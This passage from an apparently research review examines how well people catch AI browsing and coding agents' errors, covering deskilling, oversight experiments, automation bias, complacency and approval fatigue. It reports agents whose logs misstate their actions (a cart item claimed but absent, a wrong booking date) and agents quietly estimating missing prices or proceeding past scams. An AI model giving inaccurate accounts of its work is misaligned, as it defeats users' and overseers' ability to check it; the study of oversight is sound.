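Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 189 who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 82 who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that getting answers, rather than having AI available, lowered people's scores.

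But people chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison was not randomised. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start, but those problems might not reveal differences in skill or motivation that matter on harder ones. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had AI. Leaving an assistant unused is unlikely to improve someone's fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined from the start. Some of those who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.

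### Effort, practice or decay?

People don't forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes, and in the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, they lost no skill over gaps of less than a day. The drop that Liu and colleagues found must therefore have another cause, and there are two good candidates.

One explanation is that people try less hard. After a dozen instant answers, working out a three-step fraction by hand may feel slow and not worth the trouble, especially when pay doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. The extra skipped problems support this explanation. The researchers counted a skipped problem as unsolved, so the extra skips could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment.

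The other explanation is missed practice. People working alone did 11 or 12 fraction problems before the final test, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Those who copied answers got much less practice. This explanation is more plausible because, in both fraction experiments, one of the three problems in the final test was identical to an earlier one. Someone who had worked through it a few minutes before had an advantage over someone who had pasted in the answer. Practice probably matters less in the reading experiment, where each question came with new texts.

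If the problem is reduced effort, a traveller might skim the refund terms after an afternoon of delegating to a browsing agent, but read them properly the next morning or when more money is at stake. If the problem is missed practice, a rest won't help, because the traveller never learned which catches to look for. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by paying people for correct answers and testing them again the next day. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

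Their participants also had little reason to persist, while a traveller is spending their own money. Someone overseeing an agent still has the agent, so their task is to judge its answer rather than produce one unaided. A person who is no longer willing to calculate a total might still notice that it is over budget.

### Doing the task or checking it

Only two of the studies of automation and AI directly tested something like checking, and neither asked people to check an AI's completed work. Casner and colleagues gave pilots faulty instruments, and Shen and Tamkin asked engineers to find faults in code. Colonoscopy is partly similar because doctors search for something easy to miss, but the doctors studied were examining patients, not checking the software's conclusions. The other studies are relevant to oversight only if people who can do a task well are also better at catching someone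 else's errors in it.

| Study | Skill | Length of exposure | Design | Doing or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues | Many physical and cognitive tasks | Less than a day to more than a year without practice | Meta-analysis of tests before and after a gap | Mostly doing |
| Casner and colleagues | Flying, navigating and diagnosing faults | Most of a career | One simulator test of 16 pilots, with no earlier baseline | Both |
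| Budzyń and colleagues | Finding adenomas | About three months | Before-and-after comparison of 19 doctors, with no control group | Doing |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Finding polyps | 69 to 312 examinations with AI per doctor | Comparison of 13 doctors before, during and after AI use | Doing |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Fixed-asset accounting | Years | Case study of one firm | Doing, with accounts of weaker checking |
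| Shen and Tamkin | Using a new programming library | One session | Randomised trial with 52 engineers | Understanding code and finding faults in it |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Several practice sessions | Randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students | Doing |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions and reading comprehension | About 15 minutes or less | Three randomised experiments with 1,222 people | Doing |

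## How well do people catch a browsing agent's mistakes?

In experiments with browsing agents, people find most errors when they know something has gone wrong, but often miss them when they don't. The participants were mostly new to these agents and had learned to use the web by hand, so deskilling can't explain the errors they missed. The experiments show roughly how well people oversee agents before prolonged use could have changed their skills.

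### Aquarium tickets and a pizza

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies people using Magentic-UI, a browsing agent built to make oversight easier. Users can edit the agent's plan, watch its browser, take over from it, and approve any action it can't reverse. Its trace lists every step, many with links to screenshots. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology firm, who were familiar with AI agents but had never used this one, tried it in a one-hour session. They ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people review work after attending to something else.

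In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The family had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If the estimate is $5 too high, the answer is wrong by $20 for each child who needs a youth ticket but still looks like a plausible saving. The agent estimated the price in six attempts, and three of the six users noticed, but none of those three went on to get the right answer.

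The request also left some choices open. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed this wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, so it ignored the prices for residents. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

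The study's closest measure of a catch rate is three out of six, and with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. The ten wrong answers are a weaker measure of oversight because they include attempts in which the user spotted a problem but could not get the agent to fix it. The researchers had also chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors.

People did better when they asked the agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart. Only one of nine attempts went wrong. That participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant needed to look in the cart to catch the mistake, because the log itself was wrong.

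Agents' logs may often fail to match what the agents did. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had eight people check the work of three agents, including ChatGPT Agent. The most frequent error was a log entry that did not match the agent's actions on the screen. In one travel booking, the log recorded a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so a traveller who read only the log would have approved the wrong date.

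The third Magentic-UI task was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts were wrong. In most of those, the agent had not scrolled down to a section whose heading was already visible. Users may find omissions like this especially hard to catch, because every recipe on the list can be correct. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes, but thought that was "probably good enough". Users may therefore leave an error uncorrected even when they have noticed it.

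Many participants focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. This would catch an absurd total but not a plausible guess at a ticket price. Three people doubted how the agent was working but chose not to check. One saw that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it. The family trip to the aquarium was hypothetical, and participants might have been more careful with their own money. The two later studies tested other ways of presenting the trace.

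### When nobody mentions errors

People seem to notice even less when they have no reason to expect a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with simulated AI assistants on tasks such as searching the web, planning a trip and choosing a job candidate. The researchers used misleading content or tampered tools to distort the assistants' work. In the trip-planning task, for example, the assistant inflated one option's price to make another look better. Participants didn't know the study was about these distortions. Afterward, they answered a neutral question about whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

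Among people who had seen only a general notice about risks at the start, 8.6 percent answered "yes" or "unsure" (9.8 percent for web search and 7.9 percent for trip planning). Only 2.7 percent correctly described what had gone wrong. Yet before the experiment, about three quarters of all participants had said they often checked AI output.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues give the size of the group with the general notice as 101 people in one place and 183 in another. The 8.6 percent also seems to count each task separately, because 85 of the 303 participants, including those who saw stronger warnings, noticed a problem at some point. People may also forget a small doubt before someone asks about it. The assistants were not full browsing agents, and checking a trip's prices took more work than checking the format of a letter. Still, the result suggests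 that an agent misled by a web page can often pass on the error without its user suspecting anything.

### When people know they should check

People catch far more when checking is their task. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people at a university an agent's answers to everyday web tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment in a city. Half of the answers were wrong. In the comparison condition, people saw an ordinary chat interface with the agent's answer, its source links and a record of its steps. They had up to five minutes per task to submit an answer they were confident in, and they could search the web themselves.

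With this interface, people submitted the right answer in 17 of 28 trials (60.7 percent) when the agent was wrong and in 25 of 28 (89.3 percent) when it was right. These results imply a d′, the measure that Gan and Gan recommend, of roughly 1.5, so people could tell good answers from bad ones reasonably well, but far from perfectly. This d′ estimate may be slightly too low, because someone could reject the agent's wrong answer and then submit another wrong one.

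People who reached the right answer with the ordinary interface spent an average of 2 minutes and 48 seconds checking, and they often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. Doing this for every task would remove much of the convenience of delegating, so most people probably check less thoroughly at home.

The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also knew they were there to check. They overlooked an error or failed to find where it began in only five of 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings in which the agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would prefer. In the other three, from a cooking game, people saw that the result was wrong but could not identify the first mistake.

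In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) went further and told people that the agent had failed. Six employees of a large company, all daily users of language models, each examined three failed web tasks using a screen recording and the list of steps the agent was meant to follow. All six found problems. Some were obvious on the screen, such as a filter the agent had never applied. Others involved a misreading of ambiguous words like "top" or "most recent", similar to "refundable" in the hotel example.

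Even though people had a recording and knew something was wrong, they spent an average of 15 minutes finding the problems, or about five minutes per task. They were often unsure of the cause. One participant saw the agent click a search box without any effect and could not tell whether the agent or the website was at fault. Participants then spent about another 15 minutes rewriting the agent's instructions, which raised its success rate by only about 5.4 percentage points over the original plan.

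Users therefore need to do more than notice that a result is wrong. The three people who spotted the estimated youth price also didn't get the right answer. For a hotel booking, noticing may be enough if the user has not yet paid, because they can cancel the task and book by hand. But long delegation might erode their ability to book by hand.

People's success in these studies seems to depend heavily on whether they expected an error, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in what they counted as success. Reporting that something looked odd is easier than finding the correct answer, so the gap between 8.6 and 60.7 percent does not measure the effect of expecting an error.

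### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some errors begin with a website designed to mislead. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 dark patterns on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

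People supervised Operator by watching a recording of it doing the task, and they could pause the recording. Letting it play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping it counted as objecting. The table shows how often people avoided each manipulation. It groups the designs by what Operator had done when the researchers tested it without a supervisor.

| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
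|---|---|---|
| **Operator avoided it by itself** | | |
| Unnecessary extra steps | 100% | 100% |
| Option that leads somewhere unexpected | 70% | 92% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Layout that favours one option | 91% | 100% |
| Emotional wording or images | 83% | 100% |
| Too many options | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading claims about other people's choices | 100% | 91% |
| Repeated interruptions | 83% | 100% |
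| Claims that a product is scarce or popular | 91% | 100% |
| False time pressure | 100% | 100% |
| Wording that shames people who decline | 100% | 100% |
| **Operator stopped to ask the user** | | |
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

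Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show a higher avoidance rate in only ten, a tie at 100 percent in four and a lower rate in two. The percentages imply that only 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so the drop from 100 to 91 percent represents one person. The largest gains are harder to dismiss, such as the rise in avoidance of harmful default settings from about 4 of 12 people to 8 of 10.

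Average avoidance across all 16 designs rose from 72 to 85 percent. But part of this improvement probably came from the agent. Operator had avoided eleven of the designs without help, and if it did the same in the recordings, the supervisors had little to correct on those. Oversight mattered more for the five designs where Operator had stopped to ask. On those, average avoidance rose from 33 to 54 percent, so nearly half of the manipulations still worked with both an agent and a person involved. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 48 people on live websites, found that the method of supervision more reliably affected how often people encountered an agent's problematic actions than whether they corrected them.

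Supervisors also avoided manipulations without identifying them. They often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This caution is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it makes the avoidance rate a poor measure of judgement. Every site contained a manipulation, so someone who stopped every task would have scored 100 percent.

### Watching only what the agent does

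People avoided more manipulations when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they reported noticing fewer. They said they had noticed none in 66 percent of cases when supervising, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people focus so closely on one part of a task that they miss what happens elsewhere. The supervisors followed the agent's path through the site and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

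The difference of 7 percentage points could be chance, since it amounts to about 12 of the 176 tasks in each condition. The interviews are more convincing. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had examined only the browser tab it opened. One said the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the bin bags the agent chose, then returned to the site and thought they might be too small.

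The display made this worse. It showed the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight people described switching between the two, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. People who are working out what the agent is doing have less attention left for the website.

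Tunnelling can be harmless. A false claim that another product is nearly sold out doesn't matter if the agent ignores it. But a traveller who watches only the chosen hotel's page won't see other hotels' prices, which could have made them suspect that the agent had chosen the wrong date.

Tunnelling differs from complacency because a person can watch an agent closely and still look in the wrong place. It also differs from deskilling. The same people worked alone and supervised an agent within an hour, and the researchers varied the order, so any difference between the conditions came from the situation and not from lost skill. But tunnelling might contribute to deskilling over time if people who watch agents see too little of the web to keep their knowledge up to date.

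### Older agents and small groups

Most of these experiments used agents that are out of date. Operator dates from 2025, and Liu, Sra and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Newer agents should make fewer simple mistakes, such as pressing the button for children when adding adults to a booking. The remaining errors may be harder to notice, so today's users might catch a smaller share of them.

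Newer agents can still miss things that a shopper would want to know. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners but went on to the checkout when a price had changed abnormally. In *ScamWorld* (2026), agents recognised 97 percent of scam websites when asked about them directly, but stopped and reported the problem in only 75 percent of runs when they had a task to complete. Agents, like people, seem to find more problems when someone tells them to look. For three of the models in *ScamWorld*, adding a short warning to the user's request raised detection by 25 percentage points.

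The samples were small, except in the study by Li and colleagues, and not typical of the public. Technology employees and university students probably know more about software than most people who will use these agents. But they were working on invented tasks with no money at stake, which may have made them less careful. It isn't clear which of these had the larger effect on how many mistakes they caught.

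### Missed errors without lost skill

The participants had little chance to lose skills by using browsing agents. None of the 12 in the first Magentic-UI study had used the tool before, and eight of the 14 tested by Zhang and colleagues said they did not use the agent mode of their AI tools. Most participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues used AI tools frequently, so earlier habits might have made them less watchful, but that would be different from forgetting how websites work.

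Lack of experience with agents could explain some of the missed errors. Newcomers don't know which parts of a trace matter or how often a log is wrong, and several people who tried Magentic-UI expected to learn where to focus their checks. People reviewing an agent's code can also check the wrong things. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected output but often missed silent errors in the code.

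Newcomers catch only about 60 percent of an agent's errors when told to check for them. If heavy users also catch 60 percent in a future test, that won't show a decline.

The catch rate also affects how much a loss of skill could matter. Suppose long delegation halved people's ability to recognise an error they were looking at. People who had been catching 61 percent of errors would miss about 30 more in every 100. People who had been catching 9 percent would miss only four or five more, because they were already missing most errors. Lost skill would therefore do the most harm among people who still check their agents' work.

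## Does experience make people better at catching agents' errors?

Experience with a task and experience with an agent may have different effects on how well people catch errors. A traveller who has booked many hotels by hand may know that "refundable" sometimes means credit rather than money back. One who has delegated many bookings may have learned which steps the agent gets wrong, or may have stopped checking. In studies of programmers and radiologists, people who know the task better catch more errors, though even experts miss many. The evidence that long use of an agent helps is much weaker.

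### Programmers checking an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues compared both kinds of experience. They had 36 people complete two rounds of three short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent error and one with a visible error. The visible error made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. The program with the silent error passed the check, but the researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

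One program was supposed to total members' charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example that came with the task would not necessarily reveal the error. To find it, participants had to read the code closely or test the program with a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

People fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome. Those who rated their Python skills higher did better.

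| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, which is only just statistically significant. The percentages are also rough, because each beginner faced two silent errors and one more fix would have raised the group's rate by about 8 points. Which error people faced mattered at least as much as their skill. People fixed the refund error 75 percent of the time, but only one person in 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes when one started just as another ended.

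People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were not measurably more thorough than those who rarely did, or better at fixing silent errors. They weren't measurably worse either, as they might have been if delegation had already weakened their oversight. But with 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm, because a correlation weaker than about 0.33 would not have been significant. A benefit and a harm might also cancel out, if frequent users learn where agents go wrong but check less often.

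### Checking the wrong thing

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the automatic check. But in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, people tested something that could reveal the error. They recognised the error in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more errors by other means.

These counts give a rough estimate of each part of the catch rate. People looked in the right place about 49 percent of the time. They recognised the error in 86 percent of those cases, and they successfully acted on 87 percent of the errors they recognised. Most of the misses therefore happened because people were checking in the wrong place. A reminder to check would not have told them to try a refund. Similarly, a traveller who has never received hotel credit instead of a cash refund may check the price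 twice and never open the cancellation terms.

People also rarely realised that they had missed an error. For 34 of the 43 missed errors (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so the people who most needed help had little reason to ask for it.

Participants were somewhat better at judging their own effort. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed, but finding an error may have made them feel thorough. Across all participants, tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when people fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

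### After feedback or a visible failure

Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 27.8 to 51.4 percent. In the second round they recognised the error in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent, although they did not check more often.

Feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so the improvement could also have come from practice with the tasks. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People who suspect a trap will look harder even if they haven't learned any more about programming. Participants' average confidence hardly changed.

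The effect of a visible failure is even less certain. People fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases (50 percent) when it came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when a correct program came in between. The failure may have made people wary, and a single success may then have reassured them.

That explanation doesn't account for how low the second figure is. People fixed 39 percent of silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round, so if their wariness had simply worn off, they should have returned to about that level. The 11 cases came from only six people, and chance could easily have exaggerated the drop. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

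### What the skill gap says about delegation

The difference between beginners and advanced programmers supports the claim that noticing an agent's errors takes skill in the task, but it does not show that delegation reduces that skill. Dissanayake and colleagues compared people who already differed in self-rated skill, and those who rated themselves as advanced may also have been more motivated or read instructions more carefully.

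A person who has lost practice also differs from a beginner. A programmer who has delegated all their coding for two years may write code slowly but still remember that refunds often cause trouble. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The comment is a reason to test such people over time, but it doesn't show that they have become worse at checking.

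### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Usage data also link knowledge of a task to better results with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task. A senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used that language could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

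Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request or confirmation from the user. When a session ran into trouble, it still ended in verified success 4 percent of the time for novices and 15 percent for experts. Anthropic adjusted these figures for the kind of work, its estimated value and whether the user seemed to work in software.

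The user's occupation made less difference than their expertise in the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. By analogy, an experienced traveller might oversee a hotel booking better than a programmer who rarely stays in hotels.

But the measure of expertise is partly circular. Claude based its ratings partly on what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so it may have rated people as experts because they supervised it well. A session could also count as a success even if it contained an error that neither the user nor the tests noticed. These data are therefore better evidence that knowledgeable people steer an agent well than that they notice its mistakes.

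Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. If oversight follows the same pattern, an experienced traveller who gets a bit out of practice may become only slightly worse at catching errors, while a teenager who never learns how bookings work could stay near novice level. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such levelling off. Their advanced programmers fixed many more errors than intermediate ones, but the advanced group had only seven people.

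### Radiologists given wrong advice

Even many years of expertise only partly protect people from an AI system's wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using a standard set of categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

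| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group, but they still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms.

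When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. A difference in expertise can therefore go unnoticed as long as the AI is right, much as the accountants' lost knowledge went unnoticed until their firm stopped using the software.

The drop in accuracy overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably helped people with some of the other mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study used a simulated system rather than a product that radiologists had worked with.

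Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested real software by having nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software had wrongly marked an aneurysm in half of the scans.

The three inexperienced radiologists rated those places as certainly normal 63 percent of the time without the software, but only 23 percent of the time with it. The moderately experienced group went from 60 to 47 percent, while the very experienced group stayed at 63 percent. This suggests that expertise can sometimes protect people completely, but each group had only three members. Although the software misled the inexperienced radiologists most, it also helped them most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found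 from 69 to 100 percent.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on a finding by the software even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Expertise may help people recognise an error, but they can still have reasons to go along with it.

Professionals may find it harder to notice what an AI has left out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten professional mammogram readers examined the same cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Among cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share they found fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. When the AI marked something harmless, they were less likely to raise a false alarm than when working without AI.

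A radiologist can examine a mark and reject it, but has no reason to look where a mark is missing. Magentic-UI's incomplete recipe lists posed a similar problem. However, Chen's readers always worked alone first, so the order of sessions could have affected their results.

### Complacency after 20 minutes

These professionals knew their work well, so lack of skill can't fully explain why wrong advice affected them. Complacency is another possible cause, and it can set in quickly. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

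For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. They still knew how to read the display, but they seem to have paid less attention to it because the system's behaviour never changed.

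People were very good at noticing failures when watching for them was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. That is worrying for browsing agents, because people often delegate a task so they can do something else.

Practice doesn't seem to stop people from checking automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found this complacency among both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. Someone who has supervised an agent for a year may therefore be as likely to stop checking its work as someone who started last week.

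### Why people miss rare errors

As agents improve, users see fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* estimates that screening misses 20 or 30 percent of breast cancers, and that perhaps half of those misses happen because cancer is rare in screening. It also says that people have little voluntary control over this effect, so telling themselves that the search is important may not help.

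Rarity can lower the catch rate without making anyone less able to tell good work from bad. The reason is that people also have to decide how much evidence they need before they object. Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure, gives the best decision for someone who knows how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If they look at every result, they will catch this share of errors:

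share caught = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

β is the number of correct results for each faulty one, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm relative to the harm from a missed error. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The table uses a d′ of 1.5, roughly what people scored when they checked an agent's answers in Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Faulty results | Caught if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Caught if a miss costs ten times as much |
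|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 99% |
| 10% | 24% | 79% |
| 2% | 3% | 38% |

Ability is the same in every row, so a user who catches fewer errors as the agent improves may be making a reasonable trade-off, because most of their objections would now be mistaken. The last column shows that people should stay more alert when the stakes are higher. But real users don't know the true error rate, and might decide how readily to object based on how often they have noticed an error. If they have been missing silent errors, they will object too rarely.

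Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. A traveller who clicks "approve" too quickly might likewise notice the wrong month a moment later, but that would help only if they could still cancel.

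Browsing agents' final answers are currently wrong far too often for errors to count as rare. Rarity is probably a greater problem with approval prompts, since an agent may ask about dozens of harmless steps before it proposes a harmful one.

### Approving nearly every prompt

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accepted 97 percent of its requests to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93 percent and describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

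A careful reviewer can still have a high acceptance rate. If one command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will accept the other 99. People can also be more critical of a plan than of a single command. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, although they may just have preferred another approach.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study of whether people notice harmful requests. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

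This decline happened within one session, so deskilling can't explain it. Fatigue or complacency is more likely. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hurrying or less careful from the start. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where mistakes had few consequences. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works badly. Still, a rate of 13.6 percent among more than a thousand people is unlikely to be due to chance.

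### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

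Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. Instead of approving every step, they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when it needs them. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical context or a correction, which offers some support for this view.

The same figures could also mean that experienced users check less. They leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted, and the data don't show whether they are watching. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so some of their extra interruptions may replace rejections. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. In 17 percent of cases, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent because they already had enough help.

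Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve each action because that was the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

How often people interrupt an agent also depends on how often it goes wrong. Anthropic's employees went from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have been checking just as carefully and finding fewer errors to correct.

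To tell whether experienced users are supervising better or just checking less, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors. If users are supervising better, they should interrupt a larger share of faulty turns without interrupting many more correct ones, which would raise their d′. If they are checking less, they should miss more errors, leading to more repairs or undone changes later. Researchers could also use logs to see whether people opened the changed files before accepting the changes.

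The researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty. They would also need to plant some errors themselves, because an error that nobody notices may leave no sign in the usage data.

### From code to hotel bookings

These findings probably apply only partly to browsing. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. A traveller can't test whether a hotel will refund a booking without cancelling it. Programmers also get quick feedback when a test fails or a program crashes, which can teach them how far to trust the agent. Users of browsing agents often get feedback late or not at all, so long use may teach them less about where the agent goes wrong.

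The gap between beginners and experts could be smaller on the web than in programming. A novice programmer may not understand the agent's code, whereas most adults can understand a cancellation policy once they find it. They still have to think of looking for it, and most of the checks in *Looks Fine to Me* failed at that step. For purchases with unfamiliar terms, such as travel insurance, they may also struggle to recognise the problem.

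Approval fatigue will depend heavily on how often the browsing agent asks for permission. A programmer may see 50 prompts in an afternoon, while a traveller whose agent asks only before payment might see one a month and so has less chance to get used to clicking through. But if the agent also asks about every cookie banner and login, the traveller may approve the payment out of habit.

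## Which designs help users notice an error as it happens?

People often check an agent's work in the wrong place, so designers have tried letting users review the agent's plan, summarising its trace, asking for confirmation at better moments, and making users think before they accept a result. Reviewing plans seems to prevent some errors, while summarised traces and well-timed confirmations mostly save time. Of these, making users think first has the clearest evidence of stopping them from accepting wrong output, but that evidence comes from tasks other than web browsing.

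### Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

A plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before it does harm. If the Lisbon agent's plan includes "filter for refundable rates", the user can change that step to "filter for rates that return the money".

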